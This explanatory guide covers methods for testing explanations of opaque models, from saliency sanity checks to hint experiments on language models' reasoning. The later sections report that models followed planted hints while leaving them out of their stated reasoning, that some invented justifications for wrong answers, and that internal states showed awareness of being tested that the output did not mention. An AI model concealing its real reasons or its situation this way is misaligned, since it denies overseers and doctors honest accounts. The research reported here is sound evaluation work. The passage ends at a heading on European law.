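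An analyst can keep more information by plotting the local values for many patients instead of averaging them. The values for asthma would fall on two points, while those for age would spread out, a sign that something else affects them. Each set of values adds up to a risk, so an analyst with explanations for all eight kinds of patient could rebuild the whole table of risks. But a sample can easily miss rare patients. Younger patients with low blood pressure and asthma make up 0.5 percent of the total, so a random sample of 100 patients has a 61 percent chance of including none of them.

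Ribeiro and colleagues' software, SP-LIME, chooses cases instead of sampling them. It picks a small set of patients whose explanations together cover the most important inputs, and it avoids cases that would repeat what the reader has already seen. This is sensible when each explanation includes ten words out of thousands, but it would fail on the invented model. Every patient's explanation can include all three inputs, so the first patient would cover everything, and adding one whose blood pressure had a different effect would not increase the coverage.

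Finding a fault in a model takes less evidence than describing the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94 percent of the test data correctly. The explanation for a single post showed that the model was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism, but the word has nothing to do with either subject. This one case was enough to show that the accuracy figure was untrustworthy, but a sensible explanation for one post would not have shown that the model was sound.

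### What people infer from single cases

People often treat local explanations as if they described the whole model. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a model that used seven inputs to predict whether borrowers would default. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, with each input coloured according to its Shapley value. They could call up more requests and invent their own. They then had to predict the model's output for new cases.

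Forty participants in moderated sessions answered an average of 2.85 of eight questions correctly, and 107 online workers averaged 2.66. Guessing would have averaged 1.86. The online workers rated their understanding at an average of 4.33 out of 7 before seeing any explanations, 4.75 afterwards, and 3.64 after seeing their test results. Over the whole study, 63 percent of the moderated group and 72 percent of the online workers lowered their ratings.

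Six participants thought aloud as they worked. One decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of anything else, and then found a case that contradicted this. All six realised that inputs affected one another, but they often misjudged how much, and some could not tell whether an unusual case was an exception or part of a pattern. Chromik and colleagues conclude that people understood the individual explanations but struggled to judge how representative they were. The study shows that people felt they understood the model much better than they did. The researchers did not test anyone who had seen no explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped a little or did harm.

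People can make a different mistake with counterfactuals, which is to infer more than the explanation tells them. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people explanations of a model that predicted the risk of disease. The counterfactual explanation said that a patient would have been at low risk with certain lower values for glucose and body mass index. Participants then judged whether a statement about the importance of the two inputs was "true", "false" or something they "cannot infer". The explanation didn't contain the answer, but only 39 percent correctly chose "cannot infer". That was the best result for any of the four types of explanation in the study, though guessing would have been right a third of the time. Across the study, people who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised what it left out.

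## Test whether an explanation is true to the model

The people in these studies misread explanations that described the model correctly. An explanation can also be wrong about the model and still sound right, because readers compare it with what they know about the world.

Software could produce explanations without ever consulting the pneumonia model, by listing whatever is unusual in a patient's record. For the 80-year-old woman who triggered an alert, it would list low blood pressure and asthma, because only a tenth of patients have each. It would leave out her age, because half of the patients are over 75. This list would misrepresent the model, since her age helped to trigger the alert and her asthma counted against it. A doctor might well accept the list anyway, because both conditions are dangerous in pneumonia. Some widely used methods for explaining models' decisions about images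 turned out to have a similar fault.

### Scramble what the model has learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested explanation methods on a neural network that recognised objects in photographs. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output, and redrew the saliency map after each step. A method fails if its map stays the same, because the map then can't depend on what the network had learned.

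Scrambling the network's layers changed the basic map, which shows the effect of slightly altering each pixel. It also changed the map from GradCAM, a method that highlights larger regions. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative effects as it traces the score back through the network, produced the same map however many layers were scrambled. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model. An outline of a bird can look like a good explanation of why a network recognised a bird, even when the outline doesn't depend on what the network learned.

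In the integrated gradients map, the bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several layers of the model, but many pixels had switched between counting for and against the prediction. When the researchers included the pixels' signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Someone comparing the pictures by eye would have missed this, so a reviewer should calculate this correlation.

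They also shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks to memorise more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. For one such network, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. If an explanation stayed the same after someone had assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, a doctor could not learn from it how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicates these results. When a photograph contains only one object, a good saliency map can look the same as an outline of the object. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed the test.

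In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods on networks that diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms (ECGs). When they scrambled one of these networks, most methods' maps lost nearly all correlation with the originals. Guided Backpropagation's maps kept some correlation, which supports the earlier doubts about it, but so did the basic map, which had passed the scrambling test in 2018. A reviewer therefore has to test a method on the model in question rather than rely on its past results.

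Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on the model. Software that calculated Shapley values correctly and then reversed every sign would pass, because its explanations would change when someone scrambled the model, but those explanations would still be false.

### Repeat the method and compare it with others

The next step is to run the method several times on the same case. LIME and most software for Shapley values rely on random samples, so their results vary. If the main inputs change their order or direction between runs, the explanation fails the test, although a larger sample may fix this. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that counterfactual methods can also return several different valid answers for one case.

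Different explanation methods can disagree even when each gives stable results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees expected the numbers to differ, but they wanted the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

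The researchers turned these concerns into measures. The simplest compares the k most important inputs in two explanations:

feature agreement = (number of inputs on both lists) / k

For the woman of 80, blood pressure and age rank highest when Shapley values are measured from the hospital average. When they are measured from a patient over 75 with neither condition, blood pressure and asthma rank highest. The two pairs share one feature, so their feature agreement is 1/2.

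Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets, using samples large enough for each method's results to settle. On a network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the basic map over noisy copies of the image, scored individual pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

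In a separate survey, 14 people said they had met such disagreements at work. Seven followed personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites the interviews as a large study in which 84 percent of users met conflicting explanations, but that is 21 of 25 people. The evidence that methods disagree is much stronger than the evidence about how often practitioners notice. Arends and colleagues confirmed the disagreement on ECGs, where maps from different families of methods had little in common, although maps from two closely related methods had a correlation of 0.96.

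Defenders of these methods reply that each explanation may be an answer to a different question. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all fit a simple formula to the model, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. They prove that unless the model is as simple as the formula, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood will fit some other neighbourhood badly, so no method can be best for every purpose. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually makes no sense until someone has chosen the assumptions. The philosopher Fleisher (2023) compares the methods to idealised scientific models and thinks this partly solves the problem.

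This reply fully explains the two lists for the woman of 80, because each list compares her with different patients. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanation methods to how they handle missing inputs and joint effects, and looks for groups of cases where the methods agree. In the pneumonia model, the two age groups would be suitable. Among patients over 75, low blood pressure always adds 25 points, so there is no joint effect left to divide between the inputs.

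But the reply helps a doctor only if someone tells her which question each explanation answers. A method is still flawed if it gives two answers to the same question, or if its maps stay much the same when the model is scrambled. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their explanations are right, either. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) counts agreement as evidence only between methods with the same goal, and warns that methods can agree for the wrong reasons. For example, LIME and SHAP both test the model on imaginary patients, so they could share an error caused by impossible combinations of inputs.

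A reviewer who can retrain the model should also check whether the explanation stays similar after retraining. Arends and colleagues trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, starting from different random weights. For the same ECG and method, the average correlation between the networks' maps was mostly between 0.41 and 0.65. It was highest for SmoothGrad, at 0.82, and lowest for a combination of Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM, at 0.29.

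Low figures don't necessarily show a fault in the method, because equally accurate networks can work differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that make the same predictions but receive different attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models and order every pair.

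The earlier retirement example shows why. If the retired patients are exactly those over 75, one model might use only age and another only retirement, and their predictions would be identical. A faithful ranking has to put age first for one model and retirement first for the other. A hospital can truthfully report that its current model relies on age, but it shouldn't present this as a discovery about pneumonia.

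### Delete the inputs the explanation calls important

If an input is important to a prediction, removing it should change the prediction. The list of unusual findings would fail this test for the woman of 80. It includes asthma as a reason for the alert, but removing the asthma raises her predicted risk.

Arends and colleagues took the 1 percent of each ECG that a method had highlighted most strongly and replaced it with values interpolated from neighbouring points, plus some noise. They repeated this until they had replaced 30 percent. The networks started with an AUC above 0.95. When the replaced points were those highlighted by SmoothGrad, the AUC fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing. It fell to about 0.65 for three other methods, including the basic map, and to about 0.75 for most of the rest. For GradCAM it was still 0.92, so the networks did almost as well without the points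 GradCAM had marked as important. A reviewer should also replace the same number of points at random, to see how much of the fall comes from the damage alone.

These results conflict with those of the scrambling test. SmoothGrad did best on deletion and repetition, but its maps still correlated somewhat with the originals after the researchers scrambled the network. GradCAM passed the scrambling test but did worst on deletion. A vendor could make either method look good by reporting only one test, so a reviewer should ask for the results of all of them.

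A weakness of deletion is that it creates unnatural cases. An ECG with almost a third of its points replaced may not resemble anything in the training data. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) warns that the output may change only because the model was not trained on such data.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a remedy called remove and retrain. The reviewer deletes the supposedly important inputs from every case, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much less accurate it is than the original. The gaps are no longer unfamiliar because the new model was trained on cases that contain them. But as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, this measures new models rather than the one that needs explaining. In the retirement example, a new model could make up for the missing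 age, so an explanation that correctly named age would appear wrong.

Later work adds to these doubts. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* shows that smoothing one method's maps was enough to raise its score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by this score alone, because it partly reflects the structure of the data. Retraining is useful for finding which inputs carry information about the outcome. To check an explanation of an existing model, it is better to delete inputs from that model's own cases and fill the gaps with realistic values.

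### Use cases where the answer is known

With most opaque models, nobody has a correct explanation to compare with the one under test. A reviewer can instead test the explanation method on a model whose rule she already knows. Han and colleagues suggest, as a minimum standard, that the method should be able to recover the model when the model is itself a simple formula of the kind the method fits.

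She can also invent the data, so that she knows which inputs are related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to show that popular methods give importance to inputs that are unrelated to the outcome. These inputs, called suppressor variables, help a model by correcting another input. In the paper's medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs the patient's age to interpret the reading.

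Some invented numbers show what happens. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of patient.

| Age group | Disease | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | No | 110 |
| Younger | Yes | 130 |
| Older | No | 130 |
| Older | Yes | 150 |

Half of each age group has the disease, so age alone says nothing about who has it. A perfect model is

score = (blood pressure − 110) / 20 − A

where A is 1 for older patients and 0 for younger ones. The score is 1 for everyone with the disease and 0 for everyone else. For an older patient with the disease, the Shapley values measured from the average are +1 for blood pressure and −0.5 for age. A doctor would naturally conclude that the disease is less common in older people, which is false.

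Haufe and colleagues list LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance, partial dependence and counterfactuals among the other methods with this problem. Readable models have it too, since anyone reading the formula would see that it subtracts a point for age. Deletion tests don't catch this problem. Without age, the model could not tell whether a patient with a reading of 130 was ill, and its accuracy would fall from 100 percent to 75, so the attribution to age would pass the test.

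The attribution is faithful in the sense used here, because the model does subtract a point for age. The error is in what the reader infers about the disease. Haufe and colleagues argue that this undermines most uses of attributions, such as checking a model against medical knowledge or looking for discrimination. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, the weight alone does not show whether the model is treating sex as a sign of ability or removing the effect of sex from some other input.

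A simple precaution is to check whether the outcome varies with the input on its own. Here the disease rate is 50 percent in both age groups. Haufe and colleagues recommend methods that relate the model's output to each input separately, which would give age an importance of zero. This would correct the doctor's mistake but hide that the model needs the patient's age. Such methods could also miss an input that matters only in combination, such as a drug that is dangerous only alongside another drug.

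Nobody knows how common the problem is. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found it in simulations with several methods, but describes its extent in practice as hard to estimate. The paper recommends testing methods on realistic artificial data for the field in question. Researchers have since done this, for example by adding artificial lesions to brain scans. These tests can prove that a method is faulty, but a method that passes may still fail on real patients.

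### What attributions cannot establish

A method can pass all these tests and still not support the conclusion someone wants to draw. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proved this for a large class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the comparison cases. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate curve for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own curve. The theorem also requires an input that can vary continuously around the patient's value, and comparison cases that include values further away. The model must come from a class flexible enough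 to behave one way near the patient and quite differently elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

A complete attribution may not show how a model's output changes with an input, even when the model has only one input. Suppose a model uses only temperature and gives a patient with 38.5°C a risk of 20 percent, while the average risk is 15 percent. Any complete method must give temperature an attribution of 5 percentage points, whether the risk is rising, falling or flat at 38.5°C. If the patient's risk equalled the average, the attribution would be zero, even if a slight fever would double the risk.

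Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of inputs. Suppose someone uses only the attributions to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near the patient, such as "the risk rises with temperature" and "the risk falls". Then

guaranteed sensitivity + guaranteed specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second kind of behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of recognising the first. "Guaranteed" means in the worst case among the possible models. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so the attributions can't guarantee anything better than guessing. A positive attribution does not establish that raising the input would raise the output, nor does a zero attribution establish that the input makes no difference. In a published study of cancer trials, researchers had concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley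 values close to zero made no difference.

A worst case might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. They trained ten networks on each, changed the inputs directly and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME and the basic gradient, did much better on some of the tabular data but no better than guessing on images.

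SHAP meets the two requirements, and the theorem limits what people can infer from the result. That is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of the theorem as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem does not apply to the pneumonia model, whose inputs each have only two possible values, or to models known to be linear.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results to other methods. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, beyond what the prediction already reveals. Without limits on the model's complexity, gradients, counterfactuals and SHAP values can all be uninformative. They become informative when the model is known to be simple enough, for example a decision tree with few levels or a function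 whose output can't change too fast. A vendor could make its explanations more useful by guaranteeing such a limit.

Someone who wants to know what happens when an input changes can still change it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes to discover whether a model responds to an input it should ignore:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in the output that matters, δ is how far the input may move, L is the most the output can change per unit of input, and n is the number of runs at random values. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five runs have a 92 percent chance of detecting a response and never produce a false positive. The number of runs needed grows quickly if the response might depend on several inputs at once. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, a 90 percent chance of detection takes about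 20,000 runs. The calculation also requires knowing L, because a model with no such limit could have a sharp spike between the values tried.

Günther and colleagues also cite evidence that a dishonest provider can manipulate explanations, so a reviewer should run the tests on the model itself instead of relying on the provider's examples.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Write down the question the explanation has to answer, and which patients it compares this one with.
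2. Scramble the model's weights and calculate how much the explanation changes. Reject the method if the change is small.
3. Run the method several times on the same case, and increase the sample until the order and direction of the main inputs settle.
4. Compare it with other methods that answer the same question, and report any disagreement that remains.
5. Replace the important inputs with realistic values, and check that the output changes more than it does after random replacements.
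6. Try the method on a model with a known rule, and on data that includes an input unrelated to the outcome.
7. If someone wants to know the effect of a particular change, make that change and run the model.
8. Repeat the tests whenever the developers retrain the model.

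## Judge a language model's own account of its decision

The tests so far assume that a separate method produced the explanation, but a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can explain its own decisions. Suppose the hospital replaces the pneumonia rule with a language model that reads each patient's notes and decides whether to alert the ward. It sends an alert for the 80-year-old woman and briefly explains that she is elderly, her blood pressure is low, and her asthma makes a lung infection more dangerous. Her doctor will find this much easier to follow than a list of Shapley values, but can't tell from reading it whether the asthma contributed to the alert.

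### Reasoning before the answer, explanations after it

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. Many models now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer because it becomes part of the text that the answer depends on. But an explanation that the doctor requests after an alert has gone out can't have affected that alert.

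A later explanation may still contain some information about the decision. An October 2025 study listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of papers on how models work internally, found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. But a model could also write a convincing explanation just by rereading the notes and the alert and giving the reasons a doctor usually would.

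The doctor should also find out which text she is reading. Models that reason at length usually produce a long draft, which researchers call thinking text, and then a short answer. Some vendors show users only the answer or a summary of the draft.

### The hint experiment

Nobody can look up a language model's true reasons, so researchers test its account by introducing a reason themselves. They record the model's answer to a multiple-choice medical question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the answer changes to A, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. If the reasoning argues for A only on medical grounds, it has left out the probable cause of the change.

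A model can also change its answer by chance, or because it gets a question right at the second attempt. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without help, and only hints that point to a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to hit on the hinted answer by guessing. The result is

acknowledgment rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning credits the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

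If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the hint is credited in the reasoning for 10 of those, the rate is 25 percent. The 60 answers that stayed the same don't count, since the hint had no visible effect on them.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they either gave models worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern or attributed an answer to an authority. These features influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

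Anthropic applied the method to two reasoning models in its 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39 percent of the time. When the hint gave the answer along with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

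The researchers also trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning. The acknowledgment rate rose at first but levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this more than 99 percent of the time. In most test settings, their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time and often contained an invented argument for the wrong answer.

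### Results from newer models

Young ran a much larger version on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29 percent of the hinted runs. Models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate was lowest, 35.5 percent, when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and was 53.9 percent when the hint was the user's opinion.

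These figures depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of a few points between two vendors' models therefore means little unless both were measured the same way.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the thinking texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their output. Part of the gap may be due to length, since a long draft has more room than a short answer to mention the hint. Either way, the doctor will most likely see only the final answer, where the hint is acknowledged less often.

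Asking the model a direct question can help. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) covers more than 9,000 test cases across 11 models. The models almost never mentioned hints unprompted, but they reported them when researchers asked. When required to report hints, the models also reported some that did not exist, so a doctor can use such a report to decide what to check but can't treat it as established.

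Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, all released in 2026, still follow some wrong hints. Their failures to mention a hint are harder to interpret because the developers release only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentioned.

Real hospital notes are full of hints. If a nurse has written "probably fine to wait", a language model may follow her opinion but cite only the patient's blood pressure in its explanation. The doctor would then think the model had reached its judgement independently of the nurse.

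### Does written reasoning count as an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a model's written reasoning can mislead people and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The hint experiments are good evidence that it isn't sufficient, because someone could read all of the reasoning and still not know why the answer changed.

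One reply is that an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the cases that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Every short explanation is incomplete, including a true counterfactual about one input.

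This is a fair criticism of the test, but whether an omission is harmless depends on what the reader wanted to know. A doctor who wants a second opinion needs to know about the nurse's remark above all. Incompleteness also doesn't easily excuse the invented arguments for wrong answers in Anthropic's experiment.

Another reply is that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) attributes this finding to Emmons and colleagues, among others. Someone multiplying two long numbers on paper has to write down the intermediate results, and an error in one will usually make the answer wrong. The same should hold for a model working through a problem too long to solve in one step. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of this research, reports that answers depend more on the written reasoning when problems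 require more computation and when developers have trained the model specifically to reason.

The hint experiments can't refute this reply. A hint gives the model the answer, so the model doesn't need to reason, however hard the question is. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions weren't hard enough to require written reasoning and that a model might be unable to hide its real reasoning on harder ones.

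But the reply may not apply to the decision on the ward. A model can probably judge that an 80-year-old with pneumonia and low blood pressure needs attention without writing anything first. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that reasoning is often "performative", meaning that a model keeps producing it long after settling on an answer. The hospital can test this by running the model on past cases with the written reasoning switched off. If the alerts stay the same, the model didn't need the reasoning to produce them, and the reply doesn't apply.

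The number of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that better initial training and some design changes make a model better at solving problems without written reasoning. Later training can also make it better at controlling what its reasoning contains. They call these measures imperfect, but conclude that reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

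### Tracing what happens inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can sometimes compare them with its explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total, while another determined that it had to end in 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they produced 95. When the team asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

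That is how schools teach addition, and it gives the right answer, so nobody could have found the mismatch by reading the explanation. The model gave this explanation afterwards, on request, and the task was very small. A decision based on several pages of medical notes involves far more than two groups of features.

Newer tools are designed to make a model's internal states readable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description. Reconstruction works only if the description carries enough information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model's internal states indicated that it was being tested, although its output didn't mention this.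 The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked such findings with other methods.

A tool may reveal something hidden without explaining a decision. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this tool and two others that read internal states. They gave an AI agent a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Agents with one of the tools did no better than agents with only the transcript. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The natural language tool's outputs did so for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect.

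Three of these researchers had helped develop the natural language tool, which makes the negative result more credible. But the result applies to a particular kind of prediction. Similar tools had clearly helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide some behaviour and an agent had to find it.

The leading interpretability teams now focus less on tracing everything a model does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on fully understanding how models work by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for problems that a model's text does not reveal and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it out. Lindsey reports that Claude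 Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

A hospital can't currently get a full trace of one alert, though neither team has concluded that complete tracing is impossible. If the hospital uses a vendor's model over the internet, it can't examine the internal states at all, but it can still edit the notes and run the model again.

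### Tests on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on three commercial models, using 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One experiment added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Followed the wrong hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
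| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

The last column covers all the explanations, including those for answers that went against the hint. Claude followed the hint on 80 questions and mentioned it in 51 explanations overall. If Claude mentioned the hint every time it answered against it, the acknowledgment rate for answers that followed the hint was 39 percent. If it never mentioned the hint when answering against it, the rate was 64 percent. Even at the higher rate, more than a third of the misled answers came with no mention of the hint.

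In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for an answer and its reasoning, then went back to the question and blanked out the material for one stated reasoning step at a time. Only about 10 percent of these removals changed the answer. The researchers also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, which they take as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. That comparison is weak because ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

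The 10 percent figure is more informative, but it doesn't show that the other 90 percent of the steps were made up. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) explains that when each of several reasons is enough on its own, removing any one of them changes nothing. Suppose the invented pneumonia model triggered an alert at a score of 15. An 80-year-old patient with low blood pressure and no asthma would score 40. She would still score 15 without the low blood pressure, or 20 if she were younger, so the alert would remain in either case. Both reasons are real, but only removing them together would cancel the alert.

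*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 questions of the same type and found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than wrong ones. This might be because a typical case of a disease can contain several findings that each point to the diagnosis, so deleting one wouldn't change the answer. Or the model may have recognised the case from its training and not needed the findings it cited. Either way, a hospital can't treat high accuracy as evidence that the explanations are faithful.

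*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) identifies faithfulness as the clearest gap in current methods of judging such reasoning. It recommends experiments that change the case, because the quality of a written explanation can't establish what caused the answer. These exam questions also have a fixed list of answers, which doctors don't have when they treat a patient on a ward. In a trial with radiologists, researchers examined the separate question of whether the explanations help doctors decide.

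### When a language model explains another model's decision

In lending, a language model may explain a decision it had no part in. A scoring model rejects the loan application, a method such as SHAP estimates how much each factor contributed, and the language model turns those estimates into sentences. The text then has to be faithful to the scoring model, and American credit rules already require lenders to describe the factors actually scored, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

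*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of such texts for credit risk, warns that a fluent reason with no basis in the data can be more persuasive than the correct one. In the pneumonia model, the Shapley values for the woman of 80 were positive for blood pressure and age but negative for asthma. A language model that turned these into prose might write that all three factors raised her predicted risk, which fits medical knowledge better than the correct statement that asthma lowered it. A reviewer can easily catch this error by comparing each sentence with the Shapley values. She should also test the values themselves, since they can be misleading even when the prose reports them accurately.

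### Check the facts, the inference and the effect of each reason

When the language model makes the decision itself, a reviewer can start by checking the facts it cites. For the 80-year-old woman, these are her age, her blood pressure and her asthma. Each should appear in her record, and the record should be correct. If the asthma entry came from an inhaler she once borrowed, the explanation has helped the reviewer find an error, whether or not the asthma affected the alert.

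Next, the reviewer tests the explanation as a justification by asking whether the conclusion follows from those facts. For example, a doctor can judge whether low blood pressure in an 80-year-old patient is a good reason for urgent attention.

To find out whether a stated reason made a difference, the reviewer has to remove it and run the model again. In an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, a language model described a short program that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The program's two settings were named "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the highest number the program could pick. After the researchers renamed the settings "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

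The reviewer needs repeated runs because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the hospital's model sends an alert in 28 of 30 runs on the original notes and in 27 of 30 after she deletes the asthma. The asthma made little or no difference on its own, so the explanation wrongly presented it as a separate reason for the alert. She has to delete every trace of it, including the inhaler on the medication list, or the model could still infer it. She should also try removing the stated reasons in pairs, in case either one alone is enough to trigger the alert.

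To find a reason missing from the model's explanation, the reviewer has to guess what else in the notes might have influenced the model, such as a colleague's opinion, the patient's insurance or the name of the ward, and change that, because removing the stated reasons can't reveal an unstated one. If the model produces an alert for another patient only after she deletes "probably fine to wait" from the notes, she has found a missing reason.

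## Give the affected person an explanation: legal duties and grounds for challenge

The person affected by a decision usually has only a letter and can't change an entry and rerun the model, as a reviewer with access could. The law determines much of what the letter must contain. These rules are most developed for credit, where lenders have used scores for decades. Medical software has separate rules.

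### What European law requires

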